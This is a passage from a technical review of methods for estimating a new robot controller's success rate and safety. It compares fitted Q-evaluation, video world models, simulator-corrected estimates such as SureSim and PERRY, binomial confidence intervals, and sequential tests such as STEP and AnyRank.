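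The percentages are relative errors in the discounted return, with γ = 0.99, so they don't measure how far each estimated success rate was from the truth. On the longest suite, the policy succeeded in 43 percent of episodes, but its discounted return was only 0.029, so an error of 5.6 percent is about 0.0016. The discounted return also depends on when a success occurs. A world model that predicted every outcome correctly, but placed each success 43 steps too early, would overestimate the return by 54 percent.

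The true returns are averages over 200 simulated episodes. If those episodes were independent, a success rate of 43 percent would have a standard error of about 8 percent of its value, which is larger than *RoboFQE*'s reported error. The experiment shows that FQE's estimates were much closer to the true returns than the world models' on long tasks, but it can't establish that they are accurate to within 5.6 percent.

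The ranking test compared four checkpoints from one training run in each suite. It used the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV),

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, taken over the policies j that the estimates order wrongly relative to policy i,

where Rᵢ is the true performance of policy i. If there are no such policies, the term is zero. *RoboFQE*'s estimates had correlations of 0.88 to 0.96 with the true discounted returns, the highest in every suite. On the longest suite, WorldGym's correlation was −0.24, so it tended to rank the better checkpoints lower. When the policies were ordered by success rate instead, the best world model had a slightly lower MMRV than *RoboFQE* on the three shorter suites.

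The pretrained vision network accounts for much of the accuracy. With a smaller network trained from scratch, the error on the longest suite rose from 5.6 to 32 percent. Adding the logs of the other three suites reduced it to 15 percent. With the pretrained network, the extra logs lowered the error by at most one percentage point on three suites and raised it from 2.3 to 4.2 percent on the Goal suite.

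### Chained tasks and a real arm

In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, a policy must complete five subtasks in a row. The log came from three environments, and the test took place in a fourth. The policy completed the first subtask 96 percent of the time and all five 76 percent of the time. *RoboFQE* estimated these rates at 95 and 54 percent. Its underestimate grew along the chain because the log contains few situations like those at the start of the later subtasks. The three world models estimated between 75 and 98 percent for the first subtask, but 0 percent for all five. All four methods underestimated success on the full chain, which is the safer direction for an error, but an engineer who used a world model would have rejected a good policy.

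The real-robot test used the block-stacking log described earlier. Three policies that contributed no episodes to the log each ran 100 times on each of three tasks. Their overall success rates were 33, 58.5 and 81 percent. The evaluation used no discounting, so the errors are errors in success rate.

| Method | Relative error | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboFQE* | 7.5% ± 5.0 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
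| Ctrl-World | 10.3% ± 10.2 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| WorldGym | 17.8% ± 10.9 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Cosmos 2.5-AC | 24.5% ± 17.1 | 0.68 | 0.28 |

For the best policy, a relative error of 7.5 percent is about 6 percentage points, so a policy estimated at 0.85 could easily be below a floor of 0.80. The advantage over Ctrl-World is also uncertain, because each result comes from three training runs and the ranges overlap almost completely. The paper labels these ranges as 95 percent intervals in one place and standard deviations in another. If they are standard deviations, the 95 percent intervals would be about two and a half times as wide.

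Either way, the ranges show how much the method's error varies between training runs. They are not confidence intervals for a policy's success rate, and *RoboFQE* doesn't test any such interval.

Other researchers use off-policy value estimates on real robots without measuring their accuracy this way. For example, *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses learned Q-functions to help train robot arms to pack phones and fold laundry, and mainly reports how well the trained policies perform.

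### When FQE overestimates

*RoboFQE* also reports that its estimates became unreliable in one experiment where the log contained only the human demonstrations, which were mostly successful. The error rose to between 19 and 31 percent, at least five times as high as before. The lack of failed episodes biased the Q-function upward, as deleting failures did. The world models also got worse, with errors above 100 percent on several suites.

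The other experiment added a policy that acts at random and never succeeds. Its true return is zero, but the Q-function estimated it at about 0.18 to 0.25 on the Spatial suite, depending on the task. For comparison, a policy that succeeded 84 percent of the time on that suite in the main test had a true return of 0.237. The random policy's estimates were higher on the Object and Goal suites, between 0.36 and 0.55. With the random policy included, the correlation on the Spatial suite fell from 0.93 to 0.54.

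The log contains no actions like the random policy's, so the Q-function has to extrapolate. A new controller that has learned an unusual motion could get an inflated estimate for the same reason. *RoboFQE* recommends the method only for policies whose actions stay close to those in the log, such as checkpoints from the same training process.

### World models as test environments

A world model can also show how a policy would behave in unrecorded scenes. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict four camera views of a two-armed robot from its planned poses. The team compared eight policy checkpoints on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The whole study included more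 than 1,600 real trials.

The predicted success rates ranked the policies almost correctly and were strongly linearly correlated with the real rates, but they were too low to be accurate point estimates.

The team then used an image editor to change the background, add small or large distractors, or replace the object the robot had to move, and reproduced the edited scenes on a real table. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that new objects would hurt performance most and distractors least. Across these conditions, the correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. The videos also showed why the policy failed. For example, when the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, the arm reached for a familiar banana instead.

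The team also generated scenes with hazards, such as sharp objects or a person nearby, to look for unsafe behavior, and reproduced some of the failures on the real robot. Such scenes can reveal dangers that would be too risky to search for with hardware, but they don't show how often those dangers occur, because the team chose the scenes for their hazards.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models on eight manipulation tasks to study which properties make a world model a good evaluator. The study collected 324,000 generated segments, many from teams in a public competition. These amount to roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete episodes of 20 to 30 segments each. In each episode, the policy reacted to the generated images, as it would when being tested in a world model. Three people scored each episode from 0 to 3, giving 2 for a correct outcome and 3 if the video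 was also realistic.

One study found that following the robot's actions faithfully over long episodes matters more than making individual frames realistic. The study's own model improved on strong baselines by 14.9 percent on its main measure of agreement with real outcomes. But this measure treats a false success the same as a false failure, although a false success is usually much worse for safety.

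*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) present methods for reducing false successes. Robot recordings contain few failures, so a video model may show an object rising with the gripper even when the grasp missed. Both methods alter recorded actions so that they are likely to fail, generate videos of the results, and use reinforcement learning to reward physically plausible ones, so nobody has to record the failures. The share of DreamTrue's videos for altered actions that showed implausible interactions between robot and object fell from 48 percent before this training to 6 percent after it. The best competing model's share was 7.5 percent, and 160 test cases are too few to tell which of the two is better.

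Tu and colleagues tested their model, HF-WM, on six general-purpose robot policies that had each run in the same 90 real sessions. GPT-5 judged the videos it generated. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by 2.41 percentage points on average. These results cover both ranking and point estimates, and they are the best of any real-robot study here.

Li and colleagues compared DreamTrue with Ctrl-World on three tasks for two-armed robots in a physics simulator. They ran four policies for 10 episodes on each task at each of two difficulty levels. People who didn't know which model had produced a video judged its outcome. The average error in success rate was 12.92 percentage points with Ctrl-World and 7.08 with DreamTrue.

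| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes, out of 144 | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures, out of 96 | 13 | 11 |
| Average error in success rate, in points | 12.92 | 7.08 |
| Average bias, in points | +5.42 | +0.42 |

HF-WM and DreamTrue had an advantage in these tests because both received the action sequences that the policies had already carried out. These sequences are available only after a policy has run, and they contain clues about the outcome. For example, if the gripper closes, rises and then returns to the same spot, the first grasp probably failed. When an engineer evaluates a policy that has never run, the policy has to choose its actions from the generated images, and an error in one image can change all the actions that follow.

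### Why a high correlation bounds nothing

Correlation is unaffected by a constant shift or positive rescaling of the estimates. Suppose a world model's estimate is always 0.5 plus half the true success rate. Policies with true rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 would get estimates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is zero, but the worst policy's estimate is 40 percentage points too high.

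A low MMRV can also look more impressive than it is. HF-WM's value of 0.002 comes from one predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success in 90 sessions, and (1/90)/6 is about 0.002. The value would be the same if every estimate were 20 points too high.

These correlations also come from few policies. With four policies, as in *RoboFQE*'s LIBERO rankings, even unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a 6 percent chance of a correlation of at least 0.88. For HF-WM's six policies, the usual approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.85 to 0.998 for the correlation. That interval assumes that the six are a random sample of the policies an engineer might test. A seventh policy with an unfamiliar motion could be far from the line that fits the other six.

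The average error of 2.41 points is more informative, but it isn't a bound either. It measures agreement on the same 90 sessions, and a real success rate near 50 percent estimated from 90 sessions has a standard error of about 5 points. An average also doesn't limit the error for any particular policy.

Overestimates matter most for safety because they can lead an engineer to approve a bad policy, whereas underestimates only delay a good one. DreamTrue showed 12 of 144 failures as successes and 11 of 96 successes as failures. These errors nearly cancel, which leaves an average bias of 0.42 points. If these error rates held for every policy, DreamTrue would overestimate policies with a true success rate below about 42 percent and underestimate those above it. Under the same assumption, a policy that always fails would get an estimate of 8 percent from DreamTrue and 18 percent from Ctrl-World.

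More generated episodes don't correct this. If an engineer ran the always-failing policy 10,000 times in Ctrl-World, an ordinary 95 percent lower bound on its success rate would be about 0.17. As with the speed-blind model, the bound doesn't account for the model's error. For policies near her floor of 0.80, these rates would make DreamTrue pessimistic, which is safer. But the rates come from particular tasks and policies, and a new controller may fail in ways that the model more often shows as successes.

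### Comparing the two approaches

Each group ran the comparison that supports its own method. *RoboFQE* compared methods fairly in one respect, by giving them all the same log. But its world models adapted to each suite from only 750 trajectories, whereas GigaWorld-1 trained on more than 12,000 hours of data. The 54 percent error therefore applies to particular models with little task data, and Veo or HF-WM might do better. The conditions also favored FQE, because the policies' actions were probably close to the recorded ones. The LIBERO policies had learned from the same benchmark's demonstrations, and all three real-robot policies had learned from demonstrations in the log.

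The studies of world models also had favorable conditions. The Gemini team tested its own policies in its own model, and the episodes lasted only eight seconds. Tu and colleagues report policy-evaluation results only for HF-WM, and Li and colleagues compare DreamTrue with only one other model. None of these studies compares FQE with Veo, GigaWorld-1, HF-WM or DreamTrue on the same policies, so it isn't clear which approach is more accurate on long, real tasks.

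The evidence favors FQE over a world model when an engineer has many recordings of one task and a controller similar to the old one. FQE estimates the return directly and loses accuracy more slowly on long episodes. A world model is more useful for finding out how a policy fails and for handling a new object or background, where *RoboFQE* has not shown that its method works. If both are available, a large disagreement between them is a good reason to run real trials. Agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because both can be too optimistic when the log lacks failures.

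Neither approach provides an error probability δ that anyone has checked on these tasks. Researchers could run such a check on a simulated benchmark by collecting many separate logs, computing a 95 percent lower bound from each, and counting how many of the bounds exceed the policy's true return. Measuring a 5 percent error rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points would take about 120 logs, each with its own trained Q-function. A bootstrap bound needs a Q-function for every resample, so 200 resamples per log would bring the total to about 24,000 training runs.

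## Combining logged or simulated data with a few real trials

The engineer can get a proven bound on the new controller by running it for a small number of real episodes. Because these episodes come from the policy she wants to evaluate, she doesn't need importance weights or the controller's action probabilities. She can still use the log to choose which controller to try, because the trials supply fresh data for the test.

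### What a few direct trials can establish

For k successes in n independent trials, robotics papers often report the Wilson interval. With p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its center and half-width are

center = (p̂ + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ).

Ten successes in ten trials give a center of 0.861 and a half-width of 0.139, so the interval runs from 72 to 100 percent. The simpler formula p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) would wrongly give 100 percent with no margin, as the t-test does on a log without failures.

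The Wilson interval is approximate. The lower end of the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval is the success rate at which k or more successes would have a probability of 2.5 percent. For ten successes in ten trials, solving p¹⁰ = 0.025 gives 0.69. A controller whose true rate is just below Wilson's lower end would succeed in all ten trials about 3.9 percent of the time, so Wilson's lower end is too high more often than the intended 2.5 percent. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends either of these intervals over the simple formula when the success rate is near 0 or 1.

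| Successes | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–28% | 0–31% |
| 10 of 10 | 72–100% | 69–100% |
| 20 of 20 | 84–100% | 83–100% |
| 25 of 30 | 66–93% | 65–94% |
| 40 of 50 | 67–89% | 66–90% |

These sample sizes are typical. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports 30 trials per task, including the 25 successes in the table. *HAF-VLA* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, reports 10 per task and warns that such wide intervals are not evidence of significant differences between methods.

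A margin of 5 percentage points on either side takes about 246 trials if the true success rate is 80 percent, and 384 if it is 50 percent. (The 64 trials mentioned earlier give a standard error of 5 points, which is about half of a 95 percent margin.)

By the exact binomial calculation, the engineer needs at least 45 successes in 50 trials to show with 95 percent confidence that the new controller meets the success-rate floor of 0.80. A controller with a true rate of 0.90 passes this test about 62 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.85 only about 22 percent of the time. Still, 50 trials are far more informative than her 2,000 logged episodes, which provided about as much information as two trials for a five-second task.

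The real trials run an untested controller on a robot, which is the risk that off-policy evaluation was meant to avoid. They need a setting where a failure does little damage, such as a fenced cell with a foam copy of the fixture, but the setting must not change how the controller performs. If the engineer halves the arm's speed for safety, parts may slip less often, and the bound then applies only to the slower arm.

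### Correcting a cheap score

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) reduces the number of real trials needed by combining them with a score that is easy to obtain, such as a simulator's prediction of success. It measures the score's average error on a few real trials, then uses that error to correct the score's average over many more cases.

Suppose the engineer has a physics simulator of the arm.

1. She records the layouts of 2,100 bins, drawn at random from those the arm will face.
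2. She runs the new controller once on each layout in the simulator.
3. She picks 100 layouts at random, sets them up again and runs the real arm on them.
4. On those 100 layouts, she subtracts each simulated outcome from the real one and averages the differences.
5. She adds this average to the simulated success rate on the other 2,000 layouts.

The 100 paired trials might turn out as follows.

| | Success in the simulator | Failure in the simulator |
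|---|---|---|
| Real success | 77 | 3 |
| Real failure | 9 | 11 |

The real arm succeeded 80 times and the simulated one 86 times, so the average difference is −0.06. If the simulated success rate on the other 2,000 layouts is 0.88, the corrected estimate is 0.88 − 0.06 = 0.82.

In general, with Y for a real outcome, f for a score, n paired trials and N further scores, the estimate is

(average of f over the N further cases) + (average of Y − f over the n paired cases).

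The expected values of f cancel, so the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the simulator is. The method resembles the doubly robust estimator, which also corrects a model's prediction by its average error on real data.

The benefit depends on the variance of the estimate, which is Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N. In the example, the differences have a variance of 0.116, compared with 0.16 for the real outcomes alone. This lowers the standard error from 0.040 to 0.035, so the 100 paired trials give about the same precision as 131 unpaired ones. The simulated outcome matched the real arm's on 88 of 100 layouts, but pairing reduced the number of real trials needed by only about a quarter.

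If Var(Y − f) is larger than Var(Y), the simulator makes the estimate worse. When both outcomes have the same variance, this happens if their correlation is below one half. The engineer can reduce this risk by multiplying every score by a constant λ, which leaves the estimate unbiased. The best λ is the covariance of Y and f divided by the variance of f. It is 0.68 in the example. For an uninformative simulator it would be zero, and the estimate would use only the direct trials. For an exact bound, she has to choose λ before looking at the paired outcomes.

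For a single policy, the model's predictions need to match the real outcomes on the same layouts. A high correlation across policies, like the 0.983 that Tu and colleagues found for their world model, doesn't show that they do. Suppose a model predicts every policy's success rate perfectly but assigns the failures to layouts at random. For a policy with a success rate of 0.80, Var(Y − f) would be 0.32, twice Var(Y), so 100 paired trials would be worth only 50 direct ones.

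### SureSim on a real arm

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* introduced this approach for robot arms in October 2025, under the name SureSim. SureSim combines the real and simulated scores into one value per environment and computes a betting-based confidence interval from those values. The interval's confidence level holds for any number of trials if the environments are drawn independently from the distribution in which the robot will work.

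The tests used a Franka arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, each with a 3D model made from a single photograph. More than 2,100 other object models came from an existing collection. Trials could earn partial credit, such as 0.5 for a grasp without a successful placement. To make the simulated scores more predictive, the researchers used the same random seed in the simulated and real trials and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions for each real one.

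The evaluation covered two policies, using 60 paired trials or objects at a time and repeating the calculation on 100 random draws. The first, a diffusion policy, had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the test measured how well it handled other objects. The second, π0, is a general-purpose model that had been fine-tuned on seven objects. It was tested once with four starting positions and once without the hardest one.

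| | Diffusion policy | π0, four positions | π0, three positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Correlation of real and simulated scores | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of the differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

For the diffusion policy, 700 additional simulations narrowed the 90 percent interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Judging by the variances, 60 paired trials with unlimited simulation would give as precise an estimate as about 116 direct trials (60 × 0.104/0.054), a 48 percent reduction in real trials. The exact interval achieved about half of that reduction, probably because a difference can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and an exact method has to allow for this wider range.

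With three starting positions, π0 almost always succeeded, and the simulator could not predict its few failures. Based on the variances, 60 paired trials were only about as informative as 29 direct ones, and more simulation would not have helped. The guarantee still held, but the engineer would have done better without the simulator. SureSim has a hedged version for this situation. It gives three-quarters of the allowed error probability to the combined interval and a quarter to an interval from the real trials alone, so she can use both intervals without exceeding the total allowed error.

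Another test shows why the finite-sample guarantee matters. It compared SureSim with a control-variate method that estimates its own variance from the paired data, using one simulator setting as reality and another as the simulator, with a correlation of 0.97. The control-variate intervals could miss the true value more often as the number of simulations grew.

SureSim requires the real trials to be picked at random from one large set of environments, but no such set of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the additional simulated objects came from a different collection. In the four-position test, π0's simulated score averaged 0.820 on the models of the real objects and 0.772 on the additional ones. Adding the correction of 0.005 to the second average gives about 0.78, while the real average was 0.825. Here the estimate is too low, which is the safer direction, but an easier collection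 would have pushed it up instead.

An engineer also breaks the assumption if she tests only tidy bins or picks the layouts that interest her most. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies such deliberate choices, including which camera angles and table heights to test within a limit of 100 trials. Choosing test conditions deliberately can make an estimate more accurate, but an exact bound then requires knowing the probability of selecting each condition and weighting the results to correct for it.

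Any simulator can supply the scores. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a framework for evaluating fine manipulation, applies PPI to simulated scenes built with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs. A video world model could also supply the scores if its predictions were accurate enough for individual scenes.

### PERRY and synthetic trajectories

*PERRY* (July 2025) is for cases where nobody can run the new policy. It trains a generative model on the logged data to produce synthetic trajectories. It then corrects these with real data from the old policy, so the correction needs importance weights.

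The paper describes two methods. DR-PPI estimates average performance. It fits the model on one half of the log and computes

(average synthetic return of the new policy) + (average over the other half of wᵢGᵢ − mᵢ),

where wᵢGᵢ is the weighted return of logged episode i and mᵢ is the new policy's average synthetic return from the same starting state. It then swaps the halves, averages the two estimates and adds a normal margin. Its error rate approaches the intended level as the data grow, with no guarantee for a finite log.

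Subtracting mᵢ removes only the variation due to different starting states, because mᵢ is not multiplied by a weight. If every episode of the seven-joint arm starts from the same state, mᵢ is nearly constant, and over 100 steps the corrected estimate keeps the weighted returns' full variance of about 880. The doubly robust estimator instead corrects predictions at every step.

*PERRY* reports four tests, of which only HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, is a robotics task. In HalfCheetah, the DR-PPI interval was about as wide as the one from importance sampling alone (281.8 and 281.9, for a true return of 1,976). In a simulator of sepsis treatment, the DR-PPI interval was narrower (1.19, compared with 1.58 for importance sampling alone). *PERRY* attributes the differences between environments to how random each one is and how good the generative model is. In all four tests, adding synthetic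 trajectories to the logged data without a correction gave narrow importance sampling intervals that missed the true value.

The other method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for a particular starting state, such as one arrangement of parts. It runs the old policy in the model from each starting state in the log and subtracts the synthetic return from the real one. It reweights these differences for the new policy, takes their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, and adds each percentile to the new policy's average synthetic return. Each weight includes a ratio for every step of both the real and the synthetic trajectory, so a 100-step task has 200 ratios per weight. To limit the resulting variation in the weights, CP-Gen averages them over pairs of real and synthetic trajectories with similar starting states and return differences.

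As with the earlier conformal method, errors in the weights lower the guaranteed coverage, and the theorem applies to the outcome of a single pair of trajectories. *PERRY* treats the result as an interval for the policy's value, which is an average. However, an interval that contains 95 percent of the differences can miss their mean. For example, if the model is exactly right except that it never produces the 2 percent of episodes that end in a collision, the interval for the difference has zero width and the estimated success rate is 2 points too high.

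In repeated tests with a target of 95 percent, DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value 96 to 98 percent of the time, and CP-Gen's did so 92 to 98 percent of the time. The HalfCheetah test was repeated only 25 times and the others 50 times, so CP-Gen's shortfall could be due to chance. *PERRY* also recommends using whichever of the bootstrapped importance sampling and DR-PPI intervals is narrower. This is risky because an interval is often narrow when the log lacks the large weights, and choosing between two intervals can double the error rate.

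### An FQE estimate as the cheap score

An engineer without a simulator could use fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) to score bins without running trials on them. The Q-function predicts the new controller's return from the first observation, so she could score thousands of bins from one photograph each and run real trials on a random few. The correction would remove FQE's average error, whatever its cause. If FQE's estimate were 20 percentage points too high for every bin, the corrected estimate would be unaffected. She would only have to fit the Q-function before the trials and limit its predictions to between 0 and 1.

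How many real trials this saves depends on how well the first image predicts the outcome. Suppose the controller succeeds 95 percent of the time with half the bins and 65 percent of the time with the rest. The overall success rate is 80 percent, and the outcomes have a variance of 0.16. Even if FQE predicts both rates perfectly, the differences between outcomes and predictions still have a variance of 0.1375, because most failures happen by chance after the first image. The method therefore saves at most 14 percent of the real trials.

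*RoboFQE*'s tests measured accuracy for whole policies, so they don't show whether its estimates can distinguish easy scenes from hard ones. The Q-function could also be bad. On HalfCheetah, *PERRY* used a learned Q-function to compute doubly robust intervals, which were more than 10³¹ wide. Limiting the predictions would prevent a failure on that scale, but a score from a bad Q-function would still be useless, and the engineer would have wasted her effort.

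### Choosing the policy that collects the data

If the engineer is going to collect new data anyway, running the new controller itself is not always the most efficient way to evaluate it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*, derive a behavior policy μ that reduces the variance of per-decision importance sampling. It chooses actions with probability

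μ(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) × √û(s, a),

where û(s, a) is the expected square of the return that follows if the new policy takes over after this action. The policy therefore favors actions that contribute most to the estimate, and the importance weights correct for having tried them more often.

The fully optimal policy requires a model of the dynamics. This simpler version is optimal for one step at a time, and the engineer can learn it from her log. Liu and colleagues prove that û satisfies a Bellman equation with the reward 2rq − r², where r is the original reward and q is the new policy's Q-function. She can therefore run FQE once to get q and again with the modified reward to get û. They also prove that, with exact values, the variance is never higher than it would be from running the new policy. Their analysis covers finite sets of actions, so it doesn't apply directly to continuous joint torques.

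The gain may be small when estimating a success rate. In the toy example with two grips and two speeds, firm grips succeed 86 percent of the time under the new controller and loose grips 46 percent. Choosing the grip by this rule lowers the variance from 0.172 to 0.162, so the same precision requires about 6 percent fewer trials.

The gain is larger when harm is rare, but it has a drawback. In the fixture example, only fast passes cause collisions, so the rule makes every pass fast. The following table shows what it takes to measure the 2 percent collision rate with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points.

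| Share of fast passes during the test | Trials | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 4,000 | 16 |
| 50%, as with the new controller | 784 | 16 |
| 100%, the lowest variance | 384 | 15 |

The best design halves the number of trials but barely changes the number of collisions. When every collision has the same weight, the precision of the estimated collision rate depends on how many collisions the data contain, so the engineer can't estimate the rate accurately without causing some.

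The optimization's only constraint is that the estimate remain unbiased, so the engineer has to add the safety limits herself. Before running μ, she could use the old log to compute an upper bound on the harm it would cause. Limiting the share of fast passes makes collisions less frequent but, as the table shows, doesn't reduce their total. Using a soft copy of the fixture is more effective because it makes each collision harmless.

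She should also keep every action that the new controller might take. The rule gives slow passes a probability of zero because they appear never to cause a collision. If they actually caused one 1 percent of the time, the true collision rate would be 2.5 percent, but the test would still give 2 percent.

### Comparisons that can stop early

Sometimes an engineer only needs to know whether the new controller is better than the old one. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at a 5 percent significance level and with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing rates of 0.4 and 0.8 takes only about 20. The engineer doesn't know the gap in advance, so a fixed number of trials is likely to be too small or larger than necessary.

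Adding trials until the difference looks significant is invalid because it produces too many false positives. If an ordinary test at the 5 percent level is repeated at five equally spaced points as trials accumulate, the chance of finding a significant difference between two equally good policies at least once is about 14 percent.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP that allows these repeated looks. The user sets an error probability and a maximum number of trials. After each pair of trials, STEP compares the policies' success counts and either declares one policy better or continues. It computes the stopping rules in advance so that the total probability of wrongly declaring the new policy better stays within the chosen error probability, whatever the true success rates are. If the policies are too close,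 the test reaches the maximum without a decision. STEP needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to graded scores, such as partial credit for a grasp.

Comparing more than two policies soon requires many real trials. *PACER* (2026), a paper on robotic disassembly, compared eight versions of a policy with 100 real trials each. The best two differed by 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −6 to 11 points, so the 800 trials did not show which was better.

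*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2026) runs more of the trials on policies that are hard to separate. It divides the permitted error probability among all pairs of policies. Once it has decided which policy in a pair is better, it redistributes that pair's share among the undecided pairs. With three policies and a total of 0.06, each of the three pairs might start with 0.02. After one decision the remaining two pairs have 0.03 each, and after another the last pair has the full 0.06. The method can also skip a comparison whose result follows from earlier ones, such as A against C when A is worse than B and B is worse than C.

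A simulator can help here without correction for its bias. AnyRank uses simulated results to give larger initial shares to the pairs that look easiest to separate. If the simulator is wrong, the ranking takes more trials, but its error probability stays within the limit as long as the user fixes the initial shares before the real trials begin. Badithela and colleagues report up to 50 percent fewer real trials than existing methods with comparable guarantees. AnyRank only produces a ranking, so the engineer needs a separate lower bound for the controller she wants to deploy.
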